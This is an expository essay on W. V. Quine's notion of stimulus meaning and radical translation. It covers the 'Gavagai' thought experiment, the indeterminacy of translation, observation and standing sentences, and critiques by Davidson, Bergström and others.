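# Stimulus meaning and the limits of inferring meaning from behaviour

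## What is in question when meaning is inferred from behaviour?

The stimulus meaning of a sentence is, roughly, the range of sights, sounds and other stimulations that would prompt a given speaker to accept it, together with the range that would prompt the speaker to reject it. The American philosopher W. V. Quine introduced the notion in *Word and Object* (1960) to mark how much of a sentence's meaning an outside observer could establish by watching and asking. He then argued that much of what people ordinarily call meaning lies outside it, and that no fact settles that remainder. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether he was right and what exactly he had claimed. Martin and Smith, in *On the Nature and Relevance of Indeterminacy*, joked that the best case for his thesis might be the number of rival interpretations of Quine.

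### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine built his argument on an imagined case. A linguist arrives among people whose language no outsider has ever studied, with no interpreter, dictionary or related language to help her. A rabbit runs past, one of the locals says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess. Quine called her task radical translation, which means translating a wholly unknown language from observed behaviour and circumstances alone. He knew that hardly anyone does this in its pure form, because a chain of halting interpreters can usually be found. Quine (1987), in *Indeterminacy of Translation Again*, explained that he still excluded interpreters because only the extreme case exposes how little evidence there ultimately is for saying what a sentence means.

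The linguist's evidence consists of the light, sound and other stimulation that reaches the speaker's body, and what he then does, including what he says. To test her guess, she asks "Gavagai?" when the next rabbit appears and notes whether he agrees, then asks again when there is no rabbit. She has to ask because listening would not be enough. Suppose the language has three sentences that translate as "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The speaker volunteers one remark at a time, so the occasions on which she hears the three sentences never overlap, and she cannot learn from her notes that he would have accepted "Animal" every time he said "Rabbit".

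The linguist wants to know what the speaker *would* say or agree to in various circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. Quine calls this a disposition to verbal behaviour. Sugar is soluble even if it never gets near water, and Quine compared speech dispositions to solubility and to allergies, which doctors could test for long before they understood them. He presumed that some subtle structural condition of the speaker lies behind each disposition. In *Replies*, a set of answers to his critics, Quine (1968) said more bluntly that a disposition is a hypothetical state of the internal mechanism. He also allowed the linguist every observation of verbal behaviour that anyone could make, not just the transcript of one field trip.

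The linguist comes home with a translation manual, a dictionary and grammar that pairs every sentence of the foreign language with an English one, including sentences nobody has ever uttered. Most sentences in the language have no tie to a passing rabbit or to anything else in view. People talk about their plans and about things that happened years ago, and Quine noted that a remark the listener could have predicted from the scene would carry no news. Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, described how she translates such sentences. She starts with sentences that do depend on the visible scene and works out likely words for "and", "or" and "not" from the way compounds of those sentences behave. Then she cuts the sentences into recurring pieces, treats the pieces as words, guesses at English equivalents and uses the guesses to translate sentences she can't check directly. Once she has a vocabulary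 and some grammatical constructions, the manual generates translations without limit, so her conclusions cover everything the speakers could ever say, even though all her data are about responses to circumstances.

A manual of this kind pairs whole sentences, and by pairing words it also assigns objects to the foreign words. These two functions are easy to confuse. On the usual view, a sentence's meaning is what it has in common with a good translation of it. A word's reference is what it applies to, so "Boston" refers to a city and "rabbit" to rabbits. The difference is easy to miss with "Gavagai", which is both a word and a one-word sentence. In *Replies* Quine complained that the Finnish philosopher Erik Stenius had overlooked this difference. By 1992 Quine was quite firm that the *sentence* "Gavagai" translates safely as "Lo, a rabbit". That translation leaves open whether the *word*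 applies to rabbits or to, say, parts of rabbits.

Quine's "gavagai" example, the most famous in the debate, illustrates the inscrutability of reference, his thesis that no fact settles which objects a word applies to. It does not illustrate the indeterminacy of translation, which he considered the serious and controversial claim. In that thesis, rival translation manuals differ over what entire sentences say, and make up for the difference in their translations of other sentences.

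### Not knowing what is meant, and there being nothing more to know

Suppose that a colleague works on the same language independently and produces a second manual, which fits the speakers' dispositions exactly as well as the first but translates many sentences differently. One natural reaction is that at most one of the manuals is right, and that perhaps nobody will ever find out which. In the same way, Julius Caesar had some number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, though no one will ever know how many. A dispute about Hamlet's blood group is different, because Shakespeare never gave him one and so there is no fact to discover.

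Quine thought there was no fact about which of the two manuals was correct, just as there is no fact about Hamlet's blood group. The translator has only rough procedures of guessing and testing, but Quine denied that this was because meanings are elusive. In *Pursuit of Truth* he wrote that "there is nothing to them, beyond what these fumbling procedures can come up with". In the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, his scepticism is constitutive rather than epistemological, meaning that it concerns what there is to know, not anyone's ability to know it.

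Quine contrasted meaning with physics. More than one complete theory of nature might fit all possible observations, which philosophers call underdetermination. In physics, he wrote, one is ready to believe that there is more to reality than human beings can detect, but he denied that there are undetected facts about meaning. He used "indeterminacy" to mean that nothing makes one of the rival translation manuals the right one.

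Quine already grants the linguist every possible observation of verbal behaviour. A longer stay, better recording equipment or a cleverer linguist might help if the problem were ignorance, but none of them would answer his argument. A critic has to show either that those observations fit only one translation manual, or that other kinds of facts bear on what people mean.

### Quine's two premises

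Evidence that fits two translation manuals falls far short of showing that there is no fact about which is right, so Quine needed further premises to reach that conclusion.

One premise is that people learn language from other people, using cues that both sides can observe. Quine's smallest example is "Ouch". Parents cannot feel a child's pain, so they encourage the word when they see a wince or a blow, and discourage it when the child is plainly unhurt. They teach "red" by checking what the child is looking at. A man who cannot tell red from green by the usual means may still satisfy his teachers by using brightness, shape and setting to apply "red" to roughly the right things. Quine compared speakers of one language to bushes clipped into identical elephants, with quite different twigs and branches inside.

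Quine concluded from this that if a person's command of the language passes every public check, nothing else about their mental life counts for or against their mastery of it. On this view, linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what overt behaviour in observable circumstances can show. Quine granted that the linguist has meagre evidence, but held that native speakers never had any other kind.

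This is a restricted kind of behaviourism. Quine held that behaviourism is optional in psychology but unavoidable in linguistics. He also quoted with approval the philosopher John Dewey's statement that "meaning is primarily a property of behavior", and presented indeterminacy as a consequence of that view. Decock (2010), in *Quine's Antimentalism in Linguistics*, reports that many philosophers now complain that the thought experiment is far-fetched or that it rests on an obsolete behaviourism. Quine agreed with critics who said that the indeterminacy thesis follows from his behaviourism, but disagreed when they took the thesis to refute that behaviourism.

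Someone can accept the whole account of "Ouch" and "red" and still question the step from learning to meaning. Learners have only public evidence, which shows how they could be corrected, but it does not obviously follow that what they end up with contains no more than that evidence. Learners may bring a good deal to the task themselves, and if all human beings bring much the same equipment, they might agree on meanings that the public cues alone would never have fixed. Quine would answer that this shared equipment matters to meaning only so far as it shows up in what people are disposed to say. But that answer restates the behaviourist premise, and anyone who doubts the premise will want independent support for it.

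His other premise is physicalism. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Quine's version, either all the physical facts together determine the facts about a subject or there are no facts about that subject. Physical facts do determine temperature, for example, since the average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules fixes how hot the gas is. Quine would deny that two physically identical gases could differ in temperature, because there would be nothing for the difference to consist in.

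According to behaviourism, the only physical facts that can bear on meaning are facts about what speakers are disposed to do in observable circumstances. If two translation manuals fit all of those facts, no relevant physical fact favours either. According to physicalism, there is also no non-physical fact of meaning that could decide between them. Together, these premises imply that there is no fact about which manual is right.

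Quine's argument for the indeterminacy of translation depends mostly on his behaviourism. A speaker's brain, history and surroundings are also physical, so a philosopher who thinks they bear on meaning can be as strict a physicalist as Quine and still expect only one translation manual to be correct.

### Stating the thesis

Quine had some trouble putting his claim into words. Section 7 of *Word and Object* opens with what he called a first, uncritical picture, in which two men have exactly the same dispositions to verbal behaviour. Whatever happens to them, they say the same things and accept the same sentences, yet in a wide range of cases they mean radically different things by their words.

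Quine himself raised the objection that the claim seems empty if the difference in meaning never shows in anything either man says or would say. He could hardly dismiss it, since his own premise is that meaning holds nothing beyond what behaviour can show. He needed a version of the claim that did not mention hidden meanings.

Quine's next attempt used a single speaker. He claimed that each of the infinitely many sentences in the speaker's language could be matched with a sentence of the same language so that the whole pattern of dispositions stayed the same, even though countless sentences were paired with sentences in no way equivalent to them. In 1968 he conceded to the philosopher Gilbert Harman that this had failed. It probably failed because swapping a short, everyday sentence with a long one that nobody would volunteer would change what people are disposed to say. Quine accepted Harman's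 repair, which considers only dispositions to agree or disagree with a sentence when someone asks.

The version of Quine's thesis that lasted is that linguists could write manuals for translating one language into another that all fit the totality of speech dispositions yet conflict with each other, giving countless sentences translations that are not even loosely equivalent. This version doesn't refer to hidden meanings, only to manuals, which people can write down and compare. Quine added that the more firmly a sentence is tied to non-verbal stimulation, the less the manuals can diverge over it. Two manuals will agree about "Gavagai" as a sentence, and any serious disagreement will be over sentences with no such tie.

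Even this wording made Quine uneasy, because it uses the idea of equivalent sentences to cast doubt on that idea. He came to prefer a plainer test, that each translator would reject some of the other's translations. In *Pursuit of Truth* he added that someone who alternated between the two manuals from sentence to sentence would produce incoherent passages of English, although either manual would work well if used consistently.

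The philosopher Robert Kirk raised a further difficulty. Two translators with rival manuals will make different reports in English. One will say "He told me that the river is rising", and the other will report that the speaker said something else. The translators therefore differ in their speech dispositions, and the thesis as stated is false. Quine granted the point and made an exception for indirect quotation and for reports of belief and similar attitudes. His reason, which he credited to Harman, was that such reports about foreign speakers already depend on a choice of manual. But if that choice is not a matter of fact, then what the foreign speaker said or believes is not a matter of fact either, within the same limits.

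The restatement also gives some content to the original picture of the two men. If there were two rival manuals for the foreign language, one could translate English into it with the first and back into English with the second, producing a perverse translation of English into English. So in principle the thesis applies to speakers of the same language as well as to speakers of different ones. Whether such rival manuals exist is a separate question, which rewording the thesis cannot settle.

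### Translation in practice

Quine never denied that translation works. When Stenius suggested that the linguist would do better to learn the language from within, Quine was dismayed that Stenius had read his chapter as instructions for fieldwork. Quine also did not think the word "meaning" was nonsense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, he thought meaning was a fit subject for scientific clarification but too unclear to use in explaining anything else.

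Quine's translator can tell a good translation manual from a bad one by whether conversation runs smoothly and negotiations succeed, or people look baffled or give answers that don't fit. She tries to avoid attributing obviously false beliefs to the speakers and to keep their grammar simple enough for their children to learn. These aims sometimes conflict, and no formula determines how strange a belief she should attribute to the speakers to avoid a strange rule of grammar. Quine considered manuals better or worse rather than simply right or wrong.

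Quine did not expect working linguists to run into rival translation manuals. A linguist assumes that the people she is studying think much as she does until they give her reason to doubt it, and she reads her own categories into their language wherever their behaviour allows it. Quine thought this entirely sensible, but he argued that a radical translator "is bound to impose about as much as he discovers".

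## What is stimulus meaning, and how would an observer establish it?

To test a translation of "Gavagai", the linguist has to know when the speaker is agreeing with her. She can't safely rely on gestures because, as Quine noted, Turkish gestures for yes and no are nearly the reverse of English ones. Suppose she asks "Gavagai?" and similar questions near rabbits and keeps hearing two answers, "Evet" and "Yok". She suspects that they mean "yes" and "no" but doesn't know which is which.

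Quine suggested two experiments an observer could use to identify a speaker's words for "yes" and "no". She can repeat the speaker's own remarks back to him. People usually agree with what they have just said, so if he keeps answering "Evet", that suggests "Evet" means "yes". She can also answer his remarks, sometimes with "Evet" and sometimes with "Yok", and see which he takes more calmly. Neither experiment is conclusive, so her guess is a working hypothesis, which she can replace if all her later work goes badly.

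Once she can recognise agreement, she can put sentences to the speaker instead of waiting for his remarks. Asking carries some risk, because a question can suggest its own answer. Quine later compared the benefit of asking to the advantage physicists have over astronomers in being able to experiment rather than only watch.

### From agreement to prompting

A list of the scenes in which the speaker agreed would still mislead the observer, because it would include things that had nothing to do with his agreeing. Suppose she asks about a sentence that means someone is away tracking a giraffe. On a day when someone is, the speaker will accept the sentence whether a rabbit, a tree or a cooking pot is in front of him. On a day when nobody is hunting, he will reject it in front of the same things.

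Quine therefore counted only the stimulations that *prompt*, or bring about, a verdict. The linguist usually judges this from the way the speaker's eyes scan the scene or from a sudden look of recognition. For a more formal check, she can ask the question, present a new stimulation, and ask again. If the answer reverses, the new stimulation prompted the second answer.

Quine defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence *S* for a given speaker as an ordered pair of classes of stimulations, the affirmative stimulus meaning followed by the negative. A stimulation *s* belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning if and only if there is some stimulation *s′* such that the speaker would answer no to *S* after receiving *s′*, and would then answer yes to the same question after receiving *s*. The negative stimulus meaning has the same definition with "yes" and "no" swapped.

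The definition handles the giraffe example. If the speaker already believes that someone is out hunting, he agrees both before and after he sees a rabbit, and if he believes no one is, he disagrees both times. Seeing a rabbit never changes his answer, so the sight of one belongs to neither class.

The table below applies the definition to five invented scenes. The speaker answers "Gavagai?" and the linguist, in the same position, answers "Rabbit?".

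| Scene | Speaker on "Gavagai?" | Linguist on "Rabbit?" | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rabbit crosses open ground | Assent | Assent | Affirmative |
| A lifelike model rabbit stands in the same light | Assent | Assent | Affirmative |
| A white goat stands alone in full view | Dissent | Dissent | Negative |
| Something half-hidden stirs in long grass | No verdict | No verdict | Neither |
| A blinding flash stuns the viewer | No verdict | No verdict | Neither |

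The linguist shows the speaker the goat and asks "Gavagai?", and he says no. She then shows him the rabbit and asks again, and he says yes, which puts the rabbit scene in the affirmative class. Showing him the rabbit first and then the goat puts the goat scene in the negative class. His answer about the goat also counts against translating "Gavagai" as "Animal" or "White". The movement in the grass leaves him undecided and the flash leaves him unable to answer, so those scenes fall in neither class. The linguist therefore cannot work out the negative class from the affirmative one, and does better to compare both.

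### What counts as a stimulation

The model rabbit in the table shows why Quine spoke of stimulations rather than rabbits. A good enough model produces the same stimulation as a rabbit, so the speaker gives the same answer. Conversely, he may fail to make out a real rabbit in the grass. To learn what his answers depend on, the linguist has to match them to what reaches his senses rather than to which animals are present.

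For vision, Quine took a stimulation to be the pattern of coloured light that strikes the eye. He did not want to look further inside the head, because each person's private habits and nerve pathways have no bearing on shared usage. Other people can roughly check the light at the eye by noting where the speaker stands and which way he faces. Quine included the whole field of view, partly because a sentence like "Fine weather" does not depend on any one part of the scene. He treated the other senses the same way.

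A stimulation also has to last for some time, because a single instant could not show movement. The philosopher Donald Davidson also pointed out that an image of a rabbit flashed during a sequence otherwise without rabbits might not prompt a speaker to assent, although the same image would in a more favourable sequence. So Quine used stretches of changing light, up to a maximum length he called the modulus. Ideally, the speaker would wear a blindfold before and after each stretch.

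The length of the modulus is a matter of convenience, but it affects the results. Suppose a rabbit ran behind a bush five seconds ago and the speaker now sees only the bush. With a modulus of two seconds, his present stimulation includes only the bush, while a modulus of ten seconds can include the rabbit as well. Quine needed a boundary like this because he wanted to describe a person's current language separately from the history that produced it. Someone who points at an unarmed man and says "That man shoots well" is responding to a familiar face, but he relies on shooting he saw long ago.

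A complete description of a stimulus meaning must therefore specify the sentence, the speaker, the date and the length of the modulus in seconds. The date matters because the same stimulation might prompt a speaker to accept a sentence on Monday and reject it on Friday. Quine would conclude that the sentence's meaning for the speaker had changed, and would put the stimulation in a different class on each date. This keeps the two classes from overlapping, but it also means counting what others might call a change of mind as a change of stimulus meaning.

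Most of the stimulations in either class will never occur, since the definition concerns what the speaker *would* do. Quine therefore treated a stimulation as a repeatable type of event, which can happen many times or not at all. This allows stimulus meaning to differ even between words that apply to nothing. There are no unicorns or goblins, but some patterns of light would get a yes to "Unicorn?" and not to "Goblin?". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed to draw such distinctions by describing imaginary circumstances to people and asking whether they would apply the word. Quine's linguist cannot do that at the start, because she cannot yet describe those circumstances in the speaker's language.

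### From a few answers to a stimulus meaning

The linguist can try only a tiny sample of the possible stimulations, and she cannot measure the light at anyone's eye in the detail that the definition requires. She relies on noticing that the scenes that prompt assent to "Gavagai" share a conspicuous feature, a glimpse of a rabbit. She expects the next rabbit to prompt assent too, and it does. Quine thought this was ordinary inductive reasoning, with the usual uncertainty.

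Dolan (1967), in *A Note on Quine's Theory of Radical Translation*, found three inductions where Quine mentions one. First, the linguist infers one speaker's two enormous classes of stimulations from a handful of answers. Second, she infers what nearly everyone in the community would say from a few informants. Third, she infers from the observation sentences she has handled well that her manual will handle all the others. Dolan thought the first inference raised only technical difficulties. But he argued that nobody could even begin to justify the third without studying the language's grammar, which observation of single scenes does not supply. That study would have to cover how the language builds longer expressions out of shorter ones, as English does in "a rabbit that has leaves in its mouth".

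### Occasion, standing and observation sentences

The method works much better for some sentences than for others. Quine called a sentence an occasion sentence if speakers assent to it or dissent from it only when a present stimulation prompts them. Examples are "Gavagai", "Red", "It hurts" and "His face is dirty". A speaker who accepted "Red" a minute ago has to look again before answering now.

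A speaker can repeat his old answer to a standing sentence without fresh prompting, though experience can still change that answer. Quine's examples include "The crocuses are out", which a speaker may be prompted to accept once a year, and "The *Times* has come", which may need a new look every day. He also mentioned the physicists Michelson and Morley, whose instrument prompted them to reject "There is ether drift". The less often new stimulation changes the answer, the fewer stimulations belong to either class, and the less an observer can learn about the sentence from its stimulus meaning.

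The boundary between standing sentences and occasion sentences is gradual and depends on the modulus. If a speaker can repeat a verdict for a few seconds without looking again, the sentence is a standing sentence when the modulus is shorter than that interval and an occasion sentence when it is longer.

An observation sentence is an occasion sentence whose stimulus meaning is nearly the same for all speakers of the language. "Red" is a good example and "Rabbit" is a fairly good one. "Bachelor" is an occasion sentence but a very poor observation sentence, because the faces that prompt a person to accept it depend on whom that person knows. Quine thought sentences could be more or less observational. He also thought scientists fall back on observation sentences when colleagues doubt their claims, since well-placed witnesses will agree about these sentences on the spot.

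An observer can establish a sentence's stimulus meaning for one person from that person's answers alone, but must compare people to show that it is an observation sentence. Dolan objected that Quine had not said how closely people's stimulus meanings must match. He expected the stimulus meanings of any occasion sentence to differ strikingly between people, because answers may vary with age, health, beliefs, attention and eyesight. Quine had already conceded that the linguist translates by "significant approximation" rather than exact identity. For colour words, he suggested comparing how answers scatter, matching clear cases in one language with clear cases in the other, and doubtful cases with doubtful ones. This is workable for "Red", but it does not answer Dolan's general objection, because Quine never specified how close the match must be.

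### Tests for "not", "and" and "or"

The linguist can also use assent and dissent to find some of the language's logical words. The tests compare a speaker's answer to a compound sentence with his answers to its parts, so they work on standing sentences as well as occasion sentences.

- A word or construction means "not" if adding it to any short sentence that the speaker accepts gives one that he rejects, and adding it to one that he rejects gives one that he accepts.
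- It means "and" if he accepts the compound always and only when he accepts each part.
- It means "or" if he rejects the compound always and only when he rejects each part.

Quine limited the tests to short sentences because people lose track of long ones. He added that the English words do not exactly match the logical ideas.

The test for "or" uses rejection because someone who glimpses a rabbit may accept "It is male or it is female" without being ready to accept either half. A test that required him to accept at least one half would wrongly disqualify the word.

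The tests also depend on the linguist's guess about "Evet" and "Yok". If she had them the wrong way round, the word for "not" would still pass its own test, but the words for "and" and "or" would each pass the other's. Because these results would be consistent, only the earlier kind of evidence would expose the mistake. People would seem to reject sentences they had just volunteered.

Quine concluded from the tests that no linguist could discover a people who believe sentences of the form "*p* and not *p*". If the people accept such a sentence, either the word she translates as "and" or the word she translates as "not" has failed its test. Dolan agreed that any evidence that people held such a belief would count equally against the translation. English speakers reason the same way about each other. When someone answers a question with "Yes and no", listeners assume he is taking the question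 in two senses.

Quine found no comparable test for "all" or "some". Whether "All rabbits are timid" is true depends on which objects "rabbits" applies to, and he held that stimulus meaning does not determine this.

### Comparing one person's stimulations with another's

When the linguist says that "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning as "Rabbit", she is comparing the speaker's stimulations with her own. Quine came to doubt that this comparison made sense. In his 1960 book he described visual stimulations as patterns of light, and the same pattern could in principle reach two people in turn. Kemp (2017), in *Quine, publicity, and pre-established harmony*, points out that the book leaves some room for that reading, but that from 1965 Quine clearly meant the firing of the person's own sensory receptors. In *Pursuit of Truth*, a stimulation is the set of receptors triggered on an occasion,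 ordered in time.

Two people cannot share receptors; at most, their receptors could be arranged in the same way. In a 1965 piece quoted in Vilardo's *Between the Proximal and the Distal* (2022), Quine called it absurd to rely on that similarity. The arrangement probably differs between people, and he thought it "surely ought not to matter" anyway. Kemp adds that if porpoise squeaks turned out to be a language, people ought to be able to translate it, however different a porpoise's nerves might be.

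In 1981 Quine tried to avoid the comparison. He called a sentence observational for one speaker if the speaker gives the same verdict whenever the same total set of his receptors fires, and observational for a community if it is observational for each member. The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström pointed out in 1988 that a sentence could be observational for a community even if its members accept it in different situations. Quine admitted that he should have noticed this, because he had once used such an example himself. "I just felt a nibble" is observational for each person fishing, but two people in the same boat will often give different verdicts on it.

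Davidson's remedy was to locate the stimulus outside the body, in the nearest shared cause of both people's behaviour, which in the usual example is the rabbit. He called theories that tie meaning to the firing of sensory nerves proximal, and those that tie it to external objects and events distal. Vilardo finds support for both kinds of theory in *Word and Object*, where Quine insists both that stimulations, not animals, must be matched and that people learn language from what they can observe together.

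Davidson also supported the change by arguing that two people might receive the same patterns of stimulation from quite different causes. If meaning depended on the stimulation alone, a linguist could interpret a speaker correctly and still find him massively mistaken about the world. Greimann (2005), in *Davidson's Criticism of the proximal theory of meaning*, considers this argument unsound but rejects the proximal theory for a similar reason. He argues that it would make the truth of "Snow is white" depend entirely on the speaker and not on snow. Quine could reply that stimulation was part of his account of evidence, not of truth. Bergström, in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, quotes him drawing that distinction in an earlier exchange with Davidson. But Greimann's objection is about what fixes the meaning of a sentence, and Quine cannot answer it with a theory of evidence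 alone.

Quine refused to move the stimulus from the nerves to a shared external cause, as Davidson proposed. He wanted to explain how people get from the firing of nerves to talk about rabbits, and he thought Davidson was assuming what needed explaining (Kemp 2022, *Observation Sentences Revisited*). Sentences such as "It's dark" also have no obvious object to serve as the shared cause. Davidson could appeal to a shared situation instead, but Quine found situations too vague.

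Bergström proposes a way to keep the proximal theory. A person's stimulus meaning for a sentence determines how they are disposed to use it, and if two people are disposed to use it in the same way on every occasion, they mean the same by it, however their nerves differ. In translation, the linguist's hypothesis would be that if she learned the speaker's language fluently, "Gavagai" and "That's a rabbit" would have the same stimulus meaning *for her*. This compares stimulations only within one body. Bergström grants that her evidence for the hypothesis might still have to mention rabbits and other external things, so the proposal keeps Quine's theory of what meaning depends on but doesn't change how anyone would find out what a sentence means.

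In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine stopped relying on any likeness between different people's stimulations. Instead, the linguist imagines herself in the speaker's position, tries "Gavagai" where she would have said "Rabbit", and sees whether the speaker approves. A sentence is observational for a group if it is observational for each member and they would all give the same verdict when witnessing the same occasion. Quine accepted that this made the translation of observation sentences less clearly a matter of fact than he had once claimed. The solid facts were now about how smoothly conversation and negotiation went when people used a given translation manual.

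Quine still had to explain why people agree so reliably. In "Progress on Two Fronts" (1996), which Kemp quotes at length, he imagined the linguist and the speaker seeing one rabbit and later another. Each finds the two sightings similar by their own standards. Likeness between their nerves cannot explain why their standards agree, so Quine turned to natural selection. Animals expect things that seem similar to turn out similarly, and those whose sense of similarity fitted the real patterns in their surroundings were better at catching prey and avoiding predators. Human beings inherited their standards from common ancestors, so the standards largely agree. Quine called this a preestablished harmony, a phrase he took from Leibniz, but he did not attribute it to divine intervention.

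Observers can look for this harmony without comparing one person's nerves with another's. In Kemp's account of a related paper by Quine, they would check, for each person separately, whether a recurring external event produces similar nerve activity each time. If many kinds of event pass this check, the two people probably share standards of similarity. Kemp thinks Quine could therefore keep his early-1990s definition of an observation sentence, with evolution explaining why witnesses agree. This gives the linguist no new way to choose a translation, so she still has to show the speaker a rabbit and ask.

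## Where does stimulus meaning fall short of what a sentence means?

Even "Gavagai" and "Rabbit", the linguist's easiest pair, do not have exactly the same stimulus meaning. Suppose the speaker saw rabbits near a certain spot an hour ago and the linguist did not. When something stirs in the grass there and she asks "Gavagai?", he says yes, although the same poor glimpse would not prompt her to accept "Rabbit". The glimpse belongs to his stimulus meaning for "Gavagai" and not to hers for "Rabbit", yet nobody would conclude that the two sentences differ in meaning. Quine called what the speaker knows about rabbits, as opposed to what he knows about the word, collateral information.

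### What everyone knows about rabbits

The linguist can discount one man's recent sightings by asking other people or asking on another day, but knowledge that the whole community shares is harder to discount. Quine borrowed an example from Davidson and imagined a local rabbit-fly with long wings and an erratic flight, recognisable from some way off. When people glimpse an animal and see a rabbit-fly near it, they all say yes to "Gavagai?". The linguist has never heard of the fly, so the same scene leaves her undecided. Asking more people won't help, because they all know about the fly.

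A bystander can have the same effect by pointing at a half-seen animal and saying "Gavagai". This will probably prompt the speaker to assent, but the word would mean nothing to most English speakers. To exclude such scenes, the linguist would have to ignore the speaker's understanding of "Gavagai" when the bystander says it but rely on that understanding when the linguist says it.

None of this would mislead a working linguist, who expects people in rabbit country to have a short expression for rabbits and settles on "Rabbit" as the translation after a couple of trials. But a stimulus meaning includes every stimulation that would prompt assent or dissent, even those she would never think of trying. It also reflects differences unrelated to meaning or knowledge of rabbits. A flash may stun one viewer and not another, and a hunter who can plainly see the rabbit's ears may say no because he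 thinks the linguist is asking whether he has a shot.

Quine argued that no experiment could pick out the stimulations that prompt assent through an understanding of the sentence alone, so stimulus meaning could not be repaired by keeping only those. When a poor glimpse of a rabbit with a fly near it prompts assent to "Gavagai", one could say that people assent only because they know about rabbit-flies. But one could equally say that "Gavagai" changed its meaning when they learned about the flies, so that the glimpse now prompts assent through understanding alone, as a clear view of a rabbit does. Even a complete history of how they learned would not settle which description is right, because the meaning could have changed step by step as the knowledge spread, and Quine concluded that no line separates the assent that comes from understanding alone from the assent that also depends on other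 knowledge.

His argument works well against anyone who has only a list of scenes and verdicts. It is less convincing if the linguist can ask other questions, such as what people would call the same animals on an island without rabbit-flies. If they answered "Gavagai", that would be some reason to think they had only ever treated the fly as a sign of a rabbit.

### "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man"

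Collateral information hardly affects assent to "Red", apart from knowledge of odd lighting, but assent to "Bachelor" depends almost entirely on it. The stimulus meaning of "Bachelor" therefore varies greatly with whom a speaker knows. The faces that prompt one speaker's assent have no visible feature in common, so the linguist cannot predict from a sample which other faces will prompt it.

For a single speaker, however, "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man" have the same stimulus meaning, since any face that prompts him to accept one prompts him to accept the other. Quine called such sentences stimulus-synonymous. He imagined a Martian who never learns when to apply either expression. The Martian could still ask a speaker about both sentences under random stimulations until the speaker's verdicts differed or the Martian was satisfied that they never would. His only handicap is that he would have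 no reason to pick this pair to compare. Quine was content here with a test for sameness of meaning that gave no account of the meaning itself.

Comparing sentences within one speaker also removes the trouble with bystanders and flashes, because these affect the speaker's answers to both sentences in the same way. Stimuli that concern the words themselves still cause difficulty. If someone shows him the spelling of "bachelor", he may say yes to "Bachelor?" but not to "Unmarried man?". Quine found no easy behavioural rule for excluding such cases and left the problem unsolved.

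A bilingual speaker can make the same comparison between "Bachelor" and the Spanish "Soltero". The linguist can become bilingual herself by learning the foreign language as a child would. This takes a long time, but it lets her translate sentences whose stimulus meanings she could never have guessed from outside. Once she is fluent, she can also tell a speaker that he is wrong and, as Quine wrote, "bicker with the native as a brother". While she is only matching his observation sentences with her own, she has almost no grounds for calling any of his verdicts false.

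But even one person's stimulus meanings can match because of something he has learned about the world. In another of Quine's examples, a Himalayan explorer uses "Everest" for a peak he sees from Tibet and "Gaurisanker" for one he sees from Nepal. Later he finds that they are the same mountain. From then on, the same stimulations prompt him to accept both names as one-word sentences, so the two have become stimulus-synonymous for him, although he learned a fact about geography, not about words.

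Quine's next example is the American five-cent coin with an Indian on one side and a buffalo on the other. A boy who has turned over a few of these coins believes that all Indian nickels are buffalo nickels and vice versa. If he saw a coin with the Indian on the front and something else on the back, he might decide that there were two kinds of Indian nickel, whereas a coin expert would decide that it was a fake. "Indian nickel" and "Buffalo nickel" are therefore stimulus-synonymous for the expert but not for the boy. They hold the same belief about the coins, but the expert holds it too firmly for a few moments' experience to change it.

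To exclude the effects of private expertise, Quine proposed to call two sentences synonymous for a community only if they have the same stimulus meaning for nearly every speaker. This test excludes the nickel sentences, because many people know no more about coins than the boy does, but it still counts "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man" as synonymous. If everyone became an expert on coins, though, the nickel sentences would pass too. Quine could accept this, since he had already denied that any line separates meaning from knowledge that everyone shares. Anyone who disagrees with him about that will count the nickel sentences as a counterexample.

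Quine suggested that people hear "bachelor" and "unmarried man" as synonyms because of how they learn the words, not because they have guessed how a survey would come out. They learn "nickel" and "Indian" from samples or pictures, but they learn "bachelor" through other words. Without its tie to "unmarried man", nothing public would keep the use of "bachelor" steady. A scientific term such as "momentum" has many such ties, so if physicists stopped treating momentum as proportional to velocity, most people would say that they had changed their theory, not the meaning of a word.

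### Sentences that present experience rarely affects

Stimulus meaning captures still less of what standing sentences mean. Quine thought a linguist could hope to translate "The tide is out" by roughly matching stimulus meanings, but not "There is a famous novelist on board". A sentence that new experience rarely affects has a sparse stimulus meaning, but it does not mean any less, because it is still connected to other sentences and still has a place in what people believe.

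"There have been black dogs" is an extreme case. Nothing an ordinary adult could see or hear in a few seconds would make him reject it. A stimulation belongs to a sentence's stimulus meaning only if it would reverse his verdict, so both classes in this sentence's stimulus meaning, affirmative and negative, are empty. Both are also empty for "There have never been black dogs", which he always rejects. Taken literally, Quine's definition gives this sentence and its denial the same stimulus meaning.

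The linguist can hear that the speaker says yes to one and no to the other, and Quine called sentences of the first kind "stimulus-analytic". A sentence is stimulus-analytic for a speaker if, after every stimulation within the modulus, he would either accept it or give no answer. The term is based on "analytic", the philosophical word for sentences that are true purely because of what they mean, such as "No bachelor is married".

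Some philosophers had explained analytic sentences as those that people would affirm come what may. Quine replied that this explains nothing until someone specifies what may come. A person could insist that he would give up "No bachelor is married" if he found a married bachelor, and we cannot rule out his example without already relying on the idea of analyticity. If "what may come" means any stimulation within the modulus, an observer could test whether a sentence qualifies. But "There have been black dogs" would then qualify along with "2 + 2 = 4" and "No bachelor is married". Requiring agreement across the community does not separate them, because nearly everyone is certain of all three. Quine admitted that his stimulus-based notions were only an "ersatz" for the ordinary ones.

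Lengthening the modulus helps up to a point. If it is long enough to include the speaker's earlier sighting of rabbits, he and his neighbour no longer differ in stimulus meaning, because they have received different stimulations. If it included the time people spend getting to know their friends, even "Bachelor" would vary less from person to person. A longer stretch of experience is also more likely to change someone's mind about a standing sentence, so Quine considered a modulus of a month. Two sentences would then match only if the speaker would give the same verdict on both after every possible month of experience, however strange. Nobody could predict his answers after the stranger months, and by then he might have revised his beliefs in ways that other people would describe as changing the meanings of his words. A match over a month would show more than a match over a few seconds, but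 it would be much harder for an observer to establish.

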